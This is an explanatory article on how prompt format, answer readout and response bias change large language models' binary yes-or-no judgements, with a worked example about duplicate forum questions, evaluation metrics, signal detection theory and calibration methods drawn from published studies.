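# How prompt format changes the yes-or-no judgements of large language models

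## What is a binary judgement, and which parts of the prompt can change it?

A binary judgement assigns each item to one of two classes, such as toxic or not toxic, correct or incorrect, or same meaning or different meaning. People used to make these judgements by hand, but they increasingly use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The user puts the item into a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and reads the judgement from the model's reply. The prompt is usually a template with a gap for the item, so the same instructions can be used for thousands of items.

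Social scientists use these verdicts to label data, such as every comment in a study of online speech. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) examines whether models can supply such labels without the hand-labelled training data that older classifiers need. Researchers also have models grade the output of other models, which they call "LLM-as-a-judge". In one task from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), the judge receives an exam question, another model's answer and the reference answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Safety teams use judges in a similar way to measure how often a model breaks a content policy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting counts directly inform decisions about releasing a model, so a poor judge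 can badly distort those decisions.

Binary judgements can also test what a model itself knows. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) pairs a multiple-choice exam question with one of its candidate answers and has the model choose between two labels for the pair. Evaluators call this kind of work elicitation, meaning the prompting and answer extraction they use to try to bring out what a model can do.

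A binary judgement measures each item against a fixed standard, so every item in a batch could get a yes. Picking the better of two replies also has two possible outcomes, but it is a different task because it measures the replies against each other. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists yes/no questions and pairwise comparisons as separate formats. Deciding whether two questions mean the same thing is a binary judgement, because the pair is judged as a single item.

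### What "prompt format" covers

Researchers use the phrase "prompt format" for several choices that can vary independently.

The first part of the prompt that can change a judgement is the instruction about whether to reason before answering. A direct answer is a verdict with no written reasoning before it. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning and then gives its verdict. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses both kinds of prompt to grade answers. In the direct version, the model must reply with a single yes or no. In the chain-of-thought version, it first gets up to 256 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) to think step by step, and must then give the single yes or no in reply to a second message.

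Reasoning can shape a verdict only if the model writes it before the verdict, because a language model produces text from left to right and each new piece depends on everything before it. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, asked for an explanation in half of their prompts, but their software discarded everything after the word "explanation" before it looked for the label. The request may well affect the label because it is part of the prompt, but it asks for a justification, not chain-of-thought.

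Many current models are reasoning models, which their developers trained to reason before answering, often with an adjustable level of effort. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for example, ran their judges at low and at medium effort. A reasoning model told to reply with one word will do so, but it may reason at length first.

The form of the answer can also change the judgement. A forced yes/no prompt allows only two replies. A stated score is a number that the model writes as its answer, such as 70 out of 100, and it becomes a verdict only when somebody picks a threshold, the value above which a score counts as a yes. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), which concerns a tool for tagging document excerpts by theme, tries both a plain yes or no and a relevance rating from 1 to 10 with a threshold that the user can move. Researchers can also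 get a number without the model writing one by reading the token probability, which is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as its next piece of text.

A prompt may also define the concept or leave it undefined. If the prompt only asks "Is this comment toxic?", the answer depends on what the model takes "toxic" to mean. Atreja and colleagues included a definition in half of their toxicity prompts, using the one the original human labellers had worked from.

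Finally, a prompt may contain worked examples, which are items with the right verdict already filled in. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3, established the terms for how many examples a prompt contains. A few-shot prompt has several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. A one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has none, only an instruction in ordinary language.

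Strictly, "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no examples. A zero-shot prompt may still ask for reasoning, and *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists zero-shot versions of chain-of-thought. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) added the line "Let's think step by step" to prompts without examples and called the method "Zero-shot-CoT". It used "Zero-shot" for the baseline, which also had no examples but asked for the answer directly. These labels are clear within that paper, but many later papers write "zero-shot" when they mean a direct answer, so a reader who sees the word above a column of results has to check whether the model could reason first.

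Studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of each choice. For their grading task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff compare a minimal prompt with a long one that adds detailed instructions, a step-by-step reasoning procedure and a set of examples. This resembles how people improve prompts in practice, but if the verdicts change, we can't tell which addition caused it. Atreja and colleagues vary four features with two settings each (definition, label or score, explanation, full or concise wording) and test all sixteen combinations. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, keep the facts about a shopper fixed and change only how they ask whether the shopper will act: an exact yes or no, a short rationale followed by the same yes/no question, or a number from 0 to 100.

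### The router question in four formats

Suppose one user of a home internet help forum asks "How do I reset my router?" and another asks "How do I restart my router?", and the forum's owner wants a model to decide whether the two questions are the same. Restarting a router means switching it off and on again, which keeps its settings. Resetting it, as the manual uses the word, means restoring the factory settings, which wipes the network name and password. But many people say "reset" when they mean "restart", so the pair is a borderline case that knowing more about routers doesn't settle.

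Here is the forced yes/no version, with no definition and no examples:

> Question 1: How do I reset my router?
> Question 2: How do I restart my router?
> Do these questions ask the same thing? Answer only "yes" or "no".

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt much like this one to filter pairs of sentences. The judge has to decide what "reset" means here and how similar the questions must be to count as "the same", then answer in one word. "Yes" is reasonable if the questions are read as coming from an ordinary person whose connection has stopped working, and "no" is reasonable if the words are read as the manual uses them. The best reply is probably "it depends", which the prompt doesn't allow. Some models also have a response bias, a tendency towards one answer regardless of the item, so we can't tell from a single "yes" whether it came from that tendency or from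 a reading of the questions.

The reason-first version keeps the two questions and changes the instruction:

> Explain step by step what each person wants to do. Then, on the last line, answer "yes" or "no": do the questions ask the same thing?

Once the model has written that a reset erases the settings and a restart does not, "no" follows almost automatically. The model could also start from why people post such questions, note that both users have probably lost their connection, and answer "yes". Both arguments are sound but incomplete, so the verdict depends largely on which one the model happens to write down.

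The third version asks for a similarity score, a stated score for how alike two items are:

> How similar in meaning are these two questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 100 (identical)? Reply with the number only.

A judge that would say "no" to both earlier prompts could give 75 here without being inconsistent, since the questions concern the same device and neighbouring actions. That score counts as a yes if the threshold is 70 and a no if it is 80, so the verdict depends partly on who sets the threshold. Bogdanova, dos Santos and colleagues built a duplicate-question detector before large language models existed, and chose their threshold by checking it against labelled pairs set aside for this purpose (*Detecting Semantically Equivalent Questions in Online User Forums*, 2015).

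The number can also measure different things. Kraisingkorn and colleagues ask for the likelihood that the answer is yes. A similarity score measures how alike two questions are, and a judge could be 95% sure that they differ while finding them 75% alike. The prompt also needs to define similarity. *SciQAG* (2024), a project that generates science questions automatically, uses a 0 to 100 prompt with instructions to score the intent behind two questions and to mark opposites low even when they share a topic.

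The last version says what "same" means:

> Two questions count as the same if one answer would satisfy both people who asked. By this definition, are these questions the same? Answer only "yes" or "no".

Even a definition leaves some room for different verdicts, though less than before, because the verdict depends on which answer the judge comes up with. "Unplug it, wait thirty seconds and plug it back in" helps someone who wants to restart the device but not someone who wants to restore the factory settings, so the verdict is "no". A slightly longer answer that explains both procedures would satisfy both people, so the verdict is "yes".

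Bogdanova and colleagues use a stricter form of this rule, under which the exact same answer must adequately serve both questions. They stress that two questions can meet this rule without having the same meaning. In their example from an Ubuntu forum, one user gets an error after downloading a Skype installer made for Windows, and another asks how to install Windows software. A single answer deals with both. *KARL* (2026), which describes AI agents that search for information, applies nearly the opposite rule when it removes training questions that duplicate test questions. It treats "Capital of France?" and "Largest city in France?" as different because they concern different facts, although the one-answer rule would treat them as the same because both answers are Paris. The one-answer rule helps forum users avoid answering the same thing twice, while *KARL*'s rule is meant to keep the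 model from practising on the facts it will be tested on.

Rewording a prompt can easily replace one rule with the other. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) collects many prompts for one set of question pairs from Quora. One prompt asks whether the two questions are "asking the same thing". Another asks whether an answer to the first question could also answer the second, and the collection flags this prompt as departing from the task the dataset's makers intended.

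Worked examples could replace a definition without stating a rule. If the prompt labelled the pair "restart my phone" and "reboot my phone" as "yes", and the pair "restart my phone" and "erase my phone" as "no", most judges would know which answer to give about the router.

### Measuring the verdicts

To measure a judge's accuracy, someone must decide which answers are right. For the router pair, the right answer depends on the definition the human labellers used, so a judge using a different definition can make many errors without misreading anything.

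Suppose that labellers have gone through 100 pairs of questions and found 50 that ask the same thing (the positives) and 50 that do not (the negatives). Two judges, with invented results, then go through the same pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same, judge says yes (true positives) | 48 | 32 |
| Same, judge says no (false negatives) | 2 | 18 |
| Different, judge says yes (false positives) | 18 | 2 |
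| Different, judge says no (true negatives) | 32 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 96% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 4% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 80 out of 100 for each judge. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that get a yes, 48 out of 50 for A. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that get a yes, 18 out of 50 for A. The two judges are equally accurate but make opposite errors. If the forum's owner merges every pair that gets a yes, using A will merge 18 pairs that should have stayed apart, and using B will leave 18 duplicates unmerged. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure this difference as leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false positives. Leniency is 90% for A and 10% for B. It describes only the direction of the errors, so a judge that makes a single mistake in a thousand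 verdicts has a leniency of 100% if that mistake is a false positive.

The tie in accuracy also depends on the even mix of pairs. On a real forum, most pairs of questions are not duplicates. If only 10 pairs in 100 were duplicates, and each judge remained as accurate on each kind of pair, A's overall accuracy would fall to about 67% and B's would rise to about 93%, while a judge that always answered "no" would score 90%. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the positives and its accuracy on the negatives. It stays at 80% for both judges whatever the mix.

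A and B could even be the same judge with the threshold in two different places. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies such decisions, separates the threshold from sensitivity, which is how well the judge's internal evidence tells true positives from true negatives wherever the threshold lies. (Collot and colleagues use "sensitivity" in its medical sense, as another name for the true positive rate.)

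When a judge gives scores, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that separation without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three pairs with the same meaning score 90, 75 and 60, and two pairs with different meanings score 70 and 40. The positive item scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Adding ten points to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but with the threshold at 72, the judge would now answer yes to one of the pairs with different meanings. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. A judge that answers only yes or no gives one point on that curve, unless someone can read its token probabilities.

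All of these measures require a reply that contains a usable verdict. Compliance is the share of outputs that follow the requested format. If the model answers the router question with "It depends what you mean by reset", that may be the best answer available, but it is non-compliant. Atreja and colleagues count a label as compliant if their software finds exactly one permitted label in the output, and they compute accuracy on compliant outputs only. This common choice can make a judge look more reliable than it is. A judge that follows the format on 60 items out of 100 and gets 54 of those right has an accuracy of 90%, even though it has delivered correct verdicts on only 54 of the 100 items. The rule for extracting a verdict can also affect the result when a reply is ambiguous. Kojima and colleagues keep the first piece of text that fits the expected format, and a rule like that would turn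 "Yes in everyday speech, but strictly no" into a yes.

The switch rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when one feature of the prompt or the judge changes. Between A and B it is at least 32%, since A answers yes to 66 of the 100 pairs and B to 34. The switch rate can also be high when every other measure stays the same. If a new wording of the prompt still left A with 18 false positives and 2 false negatives, but on entirely different pairs, accuracy and both rates would not change, but 40 of the 100 verdicts would.

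## How does a model arrive at a forced yes or no?

To produce the next piece of text, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more likely the token. For a forced verdict, only the logits of the two permitted answers matter, z_yes and z_no. If we leave out all the other tokens and make the two remaining probabilities add up to one, the probability of "yes" depends only on the gap between these logits:

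> p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

If the "yes" and "no" logits are equal, p(yes) is 0.5. If the "yes" logit is higher by 2, p(yes) is 0.88, and if it is lower by 2, p(yes) is 0.12. The difference between the logits is also called the log-odds, because it equals the logarithm of p(yes)/p(no).

The software then turns the probabilities into a word. If it always picks the more likely word, it applies a threshold of 0.5 to p(yes), because p(yes) is above 0.5 exactly when z_yes is above z_no. If it draws a word at random according to the probabilities, a p(yes) of 0.6 produces a "yes" in about 60% of runs. The one-word reply doesn't show how close the decision was, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which looks for ways to detect faulty reasoning, therefore uses p(yes) as its baseline and calls the yes/no verdict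 a "one-bit degradation" of it.

### Reading the right token

The formula works only if the program reads the tokens that the model would use. A vocabulary usually contains several versions of "yes", with and without a capital letter or a space in front. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that accepts images, 9,000 questions about whether an object appears in an image. The model always replied with a capitalised word preceded by a space. They also tried a readout that compares the lower-case, unspaced "yes" and "no", which the model never produced. The right answer was "yes" for half of the 3,000 hardest questions. The model replied "yes" to 45% of these, but this readout gave "yes" for 76%. By the paper's counts, accuracy fell from 83% to 70%. The readout makes the unchanged model look strongly biased towards "yes".

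The model may also be about to write something other than a verdict. Suppose it gives "The" a probability of 60%, "yes" 3% and "no" 1%. The formula returns a p(yes) of 0.75, although the model would probably have started a sentence with "The". *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token readings with the answers that models went on to write. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and accuracy was 35% by the first token but 41% by the written answer. For Mistral 7B v0.2, they differed on only 10% of questions, and using the first token lowered accuracy very little. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token readings when the prompt changed.

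Sometimes the first word of a reply matches an option by accident. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading would count as A. It proposes writing the beginning of the reply for the model, so that the answer has to come next.

These problems persist in newer small models. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, had five open models choose the better of two replies and answer with one character. Three Qwen3 models would have opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini would have opened with a verdict on at least 97%. Where a Qwen3 model would not have opened with a verdict, the forced first-token reading nearly always picked whichever reply came first.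 Swapping the two replies reversed the forced reading on 90% of those pairs and the written verdict on 47%. The forced reading hardly reduced accuracy, because the models were close to guessing on those pairs anyway. It can therefore be good enough for collecting verdicts and still badly exaggerate the judge's position bias.

### Why the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary

Even when the program reads the right tokens, 0.5 is the best threshold only if p(yes) matches the real chance that the item is positive and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should follow up every case with a probability above 0.1. The value of p(yes) often doesn't match the real chance either, because it is the probability of a word, and the formula doesn't tie it to how often items with that value are positive.

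Signal detection theory shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose that a judge's evidence about each item is a single number. For positive items the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean +1, and for negative items one with mean −1. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap and every threshold produces some errors:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
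|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 58% |

With the threshold at 2, the judge looks only slightly better than a coin toss, although it has the same evidence as before. Its sensitivity, which psychologists call d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. In every row, d′ is 2 and the AUROC is about 0.92. The only change is in the response bias, which here is the threshold's distance from the neutral point of 0.

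A researcher who sees only yes/no verdicts can still estimate d′ by converting the true and false positive rates to z-scores and subtracting the second from the first. With the threshold at 1, a true positive rate of 50% corresponds to 0 and a false positive rate of 2.3% to −2, so d′ is 2. This method assumes that the judge's evidence is normally distributed with equal spread for positive and negative cases, which a single pair of rates can't test.

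Adding a constant to a logit moves the threshold in the same way. Suppose z_yes minus z_no equals twice the evidence minus 2, where the 2 is the model's bias towards the word "no" on every item. Then p(yes) exceeds 0.5 only when the evidence exceeds 1, which gives the 74% in the second row. Adding 2 to z_yes, or lowering the threshold on p(yes) to 0.12, would restore the 84%.

Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, found much larger shifts in medical images. They asked MedGemma-27B, an open model that Google adapted for medicine, whether chest X-rays showed particular findings. For each finding, they used a separate set of 234 images to choose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, and then tested it on 668 others:

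| Finding | Chosen threshold | True positive rate, at 0.5 → chosen | False positive rate, at 0.5 → chosen | Balanced accuracy, at 0.5 → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding (a normal X-ray) | 0.005 | 0% → 95% | 0% → 30% | 50% → 82% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.072 | 70% → 85% | 10% → 21% | 80% → 82% |
| Support devices (such as tubes) | 0.899 | 99% → 74% | 89% → 18% | 55% → 78% |

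At the default threshold, the model identified none of the normal X-rays. Yet its AUROC for this question was 0.92, the same as in the invented example, so its probabilities ranked the images well. Wienholt and colleagues found that the best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 findings they examined, which they interpret as a bias towards "no". They had prompted the model to answer "no" if the image was indeterminate, which may explain some of that bias. They also cite a test on 37 datasets of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities also ranked cases well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them.

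Moving the threshold can't fix a model's judgements if its scores don't separate the yes cases from the no cases. When MedGemma-27B had to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye, its AUROC was 0.49, about chance, so no threshold would have helped.

Many commercial services hide token probabilities, but some let users add a constant to a token's logit with the logit_bias setting. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* uses this setting to change the threshold for a positive answer. If the user subtracts 2.2 from the positive answer's logit, the model gives that answer only when its original probability was at least 0.9, because the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.2.

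The researchers tried this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, treating the probabilities as hidden. They asked each question once, at a randomly chosen threshold, and used the replies to 1,024 questions to fit temperature scaling. This correction multiplies all log-odds by one constant, which for an overconfident model moves the probabilities towards 0.5. With one query per question, it achieved on average over 98% of the improvement it gives when the probabilities are visible. Reconstructing the hidden probabilities from repeated queries took five or six queries per question to do as well. But temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so it doesn't change any default verdict and can't remove a bias towards "yes" or "no". It is useful to people who want to set a threshold according to how serious each kind of error is, which requires accurate probabilities.

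Threshold tuning also needs spread-out scores. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of long-term memory in AI agents, the Gemma and Llama models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so the study used the more likely one. In a check of 153 judgements by Gemma and Qwen models, the less likely answer had a median probability of one in ten billion. Recording log-odds helps a little, because two probabilities that both round to 1.0 can have different log-odds. Wienholt and colleagues suspect that reasoning before the verdict would also push probabilities towards 0 or 1.

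### Where response bias comes from

Some answer words have an advantage before the model reads any item, because they are common in its training text. The prompt can add to this advantage. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat a template ending in "Answer: C", its first token favoured C on about 85% of opinion questions, compared with 32% under an instruction without the template. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were also highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of models do not hold up.

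Most studies of yes/no questions report a bias towards "no". *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested twelve open models on questions about arithmetic, short stories and everyday knowledge, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. All twelve leaned moderately towards "no". Larger models usually leaned less than smaller ones, and models tuned to follow instructions leaned less than the base models they came from.

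People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", whether the model agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, all five models showed the opposite of acquiescence on the plain yes/no version, giving between 31% and 203% more negative verdicts than on the neutral version. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

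The published counts do not support Braun's conclusion that the English bias is towards the word "no" itself, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. A judge that treats "agree" and "disagree" as opposites answers yes to exactly one of the two questions about each text, or 50% overall. A bias towards the word "no" would lower that share, but four of the models answered yes 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of "void" answers to the neutral one, although "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means "valid". The counts better fit a bias towards rejecting the clause, though some models may just have misinterpreted the double negative.

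Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a bias towards "no" in language models' answers to moral dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite wordings of the same question. For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

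Cheung and colleagues trace the bias to the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. In their comparison, described by Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed the bias strongly, while the base version and a version tuned on psychology experiments did not. This seems to contradict Bhatt and Ivanova, who also tested Llama 3.1 and found less bias after tuning. Their questions had right answers, though, and developers train chatbots to be cautious about moral dilemmas. Fine-tuning could plausibly reduce the bias on questions with right answers and create it on moral dilemmas.

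A model that answers "no" to both wordings could be favouring the word "no" or its position in the list of answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated the test on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with 1.35 million trials. Huang varied the question (approve or oppose), the order of the answers, and their labels, replacing "yes" and "no" with pairs such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the answer listed last. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for approving or rejecting.

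GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the reverse. Its overall bias in the yes/no test was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it preferred the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whatever the question proposed. In a yes/no question, "yes" is always the affirmative verdict, so a pull towards affirming and a pull towards the word "no" can cancel out. An evaluator who only reversed the question would have ranked this model among the least biased. Huang also found that the biases mattered mostly in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, so a test of easy items can make a biased judge look neutral.

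### Correcting for the bias

*Contextual calibration*, which *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced for GPT-3, estimates the bias by replacing the item in the prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A". The user then divides each answer's probability for a real item by its probability for the placeholder. For example, if the placeholder gets 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", and a real item gets 0.4 and 0.6, dividing gives 2 and 0.75. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a corrected p(yes) of 0.73. The verdict changes from "no" to "yes", as if the user had lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. With no worked examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44% to 74%.

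Later results are mixed. Bhatt and Ivanova found that contextual calibration improved Llama-3.1-8B by 7 to 12 percentage points on yes/no questions but made it 10 to 14 points worse on exam questions with four options. A placeholder may also be less neutral than it looks. If the question is whether the comment "N/A" is toxic, "no" is the right answer, but the method would correct for it as if it were bias.

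Bhatt and Ivanova instead average the log-probability of each answer over 100 labelled questions, with each answer correct equally often, and subtract that average from the answer's score on each new question. Before the correction, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to about 91% of questions about short stories and scored 59%. The correction raised its score to 88%, and the instruction-tuned version's from 87% to 89%. The gap between the two models shrank from 28 points to about one, so most of it was due to response bias rather than ability.

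The equal numbers matter because an uneven mix of positive and negative items can distort the averages. *Batch calibration*, which Bhatt and Ivanova also tested, carries this risk because it takes its averages from unlabelled items. In the example with normal distributions, if only 10% of the items were positive, the average evidence would be −0.8. Moving the threshold there from 0 would raise the false positive rate from 16% to 42%, although the judge had no bias to correct. Corrections also transfer poorly to other models and prompts. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, a transferred correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases.

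Swapping the labels requires neither labelled items nor access to probabilities. For the router questions, half of the prompts would say "Answer A if they ask the same thing and B if they do not", and the other half would reverse the letters. If the software assigns the two versions at random, a preference for A no longer raises or lowers the overall share of "same" verdicts, but it still causes errors on individual pairs. If the log-odds are available, asking about every pair in both versions and averaging the results corrects those errors too. Suppose the evidence adds 1 to the log-odds of "same" and the model's preference for the letter A adds 3 to the log-odds of A. The log-odds of "same" are then 4 in one version and −2 in the other, and their average is 1, the contribution of the evidence alone. With one-word replies, the user would see only that the two verdicts conflict. The order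 of the options needs to be swapped in the same way.

Swapping the letters assigned to yes and no does not remove a model's preference for answering yes. To cancel that preference, the user also has to ask the opposite question. For example, a user who asks whether two questions ask for the same thing would also ask whether they ask for different things. This works only if the model treats the two wordings as true opposites.

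Huang also let the models say in their own words what they would do, instead of forcing an answer, and had two other models independently classify each decision. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions. Across dilemmas, the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same choices. About 1% to 2% of the replies committed to neither course of action, which a forced yes or no would have hidden.

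## How much does the wording of the concept matter?

A response bias shifts judgements of every item in much the same way, whatever the question, but the words that describe the concept can change the question itself. If a prompt asks whether a comment is toxic, a definition can settle which of several concepts the user means. Swearing at a stranger is toxic if "toxic" means rude, but it isn't hate speech, which attacks people for their religion, ethnicity or some other shared trait. A polite post arguing that followers of some religion should not teach in schools is hate speech by many definitions, even without rude words. Replacing "rude" with "hateful" in the definition therefore changes some answers from yes to no and others from no to yes.

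A definition can also change the threshold for saying yes without changing the concept. "Rude enough to annoy someone" and "rude enough to drive most people away" rank comments in roughly the same order but set different thresholds. Any comment that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so a judge that switches to the stricter definition should change some verdicts from yes to no and none from no to yes. If nearly all the changes are in one direction, the threshold has probably moved, but if they are in both directions, the judge is either applying a different concept or answering inconsistently.

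A paraphrase should do neither of these things, because a good judge gives the same verdicts under two prompts that mean the same. But exact paraphrases are hard to write, and small changes of wording can move the threshold too.

### Three ways to ask about metaphor

王, 林 and 上垣外 (2026), in *メタファー判断における LLM-as-a-Judge の安定性分析*, a Japanese study of how stable model judges are, asked three small open models whether English sentences use metaphor. They tried three questions that they considered equivalent, each with the instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". The models' accuracy was:

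| | "Is the following sentence metaphorical?" | "Does the following sentence contain a metaphor?" | "Is a metaphor used in the following sentence?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.2% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.6% | 64.5% | 67.2% |

Only Llama scored above 75%, which is what a judge would score by always answering "no", because human labellers had marked 1,229 of the 1,639 sentences as literal.

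Llama's accuracy hardly depends on the wording of the question, yet 13.5% of its verdicts differed between the first two wordings. The study also reports macro-F1, which is the average of a score calculated for each of the two classes. The score combines the share of a class's items that the judge finds with the share of its picks that are right. Accuracy and macro-F1 together allow a rough estimate of how Llama's answers changed. It said yes to about 340 sentences when asked whether they were metaphorical, but to only about 130 when asked whether they contained a metaphor. Its true positive rate fell from about 48% to 24%, and its false positive rate from about 12% to 2%.

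About 220 verdicts changed in all, and the number of yeses fell by about 210, so almost all the changes were from yes to no. Sensitivity stayed about the same, with a d′ of 1.1 for the first question and 1.3 for the second. The new wording raised the threshold for answering yes, and accuracy barely changed because the extra misses offset the avoided false alarms. Mistral's figures fit the same pattern on a larger scale. It answered yes to about nine in ten sentences for the first question and about half for the second.

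The two questions may not be quite equivalent. Someone might agree that "prices climbed" is metaphorical but hesitate to say that it contains a metaphor, which sounds more like a deliberate figure of speech. That could explain why both models answered yes more often to the first question, but Gemma answered the two almost alike.

王 and colleagues also found that Llama and Gemma agreed with the human labels more often where the labellers were more confident. Llama matched the labels for 50% of the sentences in the least confident group and 95% in the most confident one. But 44% of the sentences in the first group were literal, compared with 93% in the second, so a judge that always answered "no" would show nearly the same improvement.

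### Sixteen prompts for one question

Atreja and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on models from 2023. They tried their sixteen combinations of definition, answer type, explanation and length on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), Google's PaLM2 and Falcon-7B, a small open model. The four tasks covered toxicity in 3,480 social media comments, sentiment in 2,210 film reviews, the stance of one tweet towards another in 1,675 pairs, and the framing of 1,301 news headlines. The sentiment task had no definitions to vary, so it used only eight prompts. In total, the models produced 362,928 annotations.

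Only the toxicity task was binary. Its definition described a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make people leave a discussion. The accuracies below are averages over the eight prompts that share a setting:

| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT | PaLM2 | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition → definition | 69.5% → 73.1% | 82.7% → 81.1% | 31.4% → 24.2% |
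| Label → score from 0 to 1 | 74.0% → 68.6% | 85.1% → 78.8% | 17.7% → 37.7% |
| No explanation → explanation | 71.3% → 71.2% | 82.7% → 81.1% | 32.3% → 23.2% |
| Full → concise wording | 73.4% → 69.2% | 85.4% → 78.5% | 31.9% → 23.7% |

(PaLM2's figures for the definition and the explanation are identical to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The definition made ChatGPT more accurate, PaLM2 slightly less accurate and Falcon considerably less accurate. Accuracy on this task depends heavily on how readily a model says yes, because the human labellers had marked 83% of the comments as non-toxic. A program that always answered "no" would beat every accuracy in the table except two of PaLM2's. ChatGPT and PaLM2 are still useful, because their macro-F1 scores were 0.65 and 0.73, while that program would score only 0.45.

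Falcon is the clearest case. It called 78% of the comments toxic when the prompt did not request an explanation and 92% when it did. Combining these shares with its accuracy gives a true positive rate of about 81% and a false positive rate of 78% without the explanation, and about 93% and 91% with it. Falcon could hardly tell toxic comments from harmless ones either way, and requesting an explanation mostly made it answer yes more often. With label prompts, its accuracy was 17.7%, close to what it would have scored by calling every comment toxic. The definition probably also lowered its accuracy by making it answer yes more often, since a model that is close to guessing loses accuracy on this dataset when it does so.

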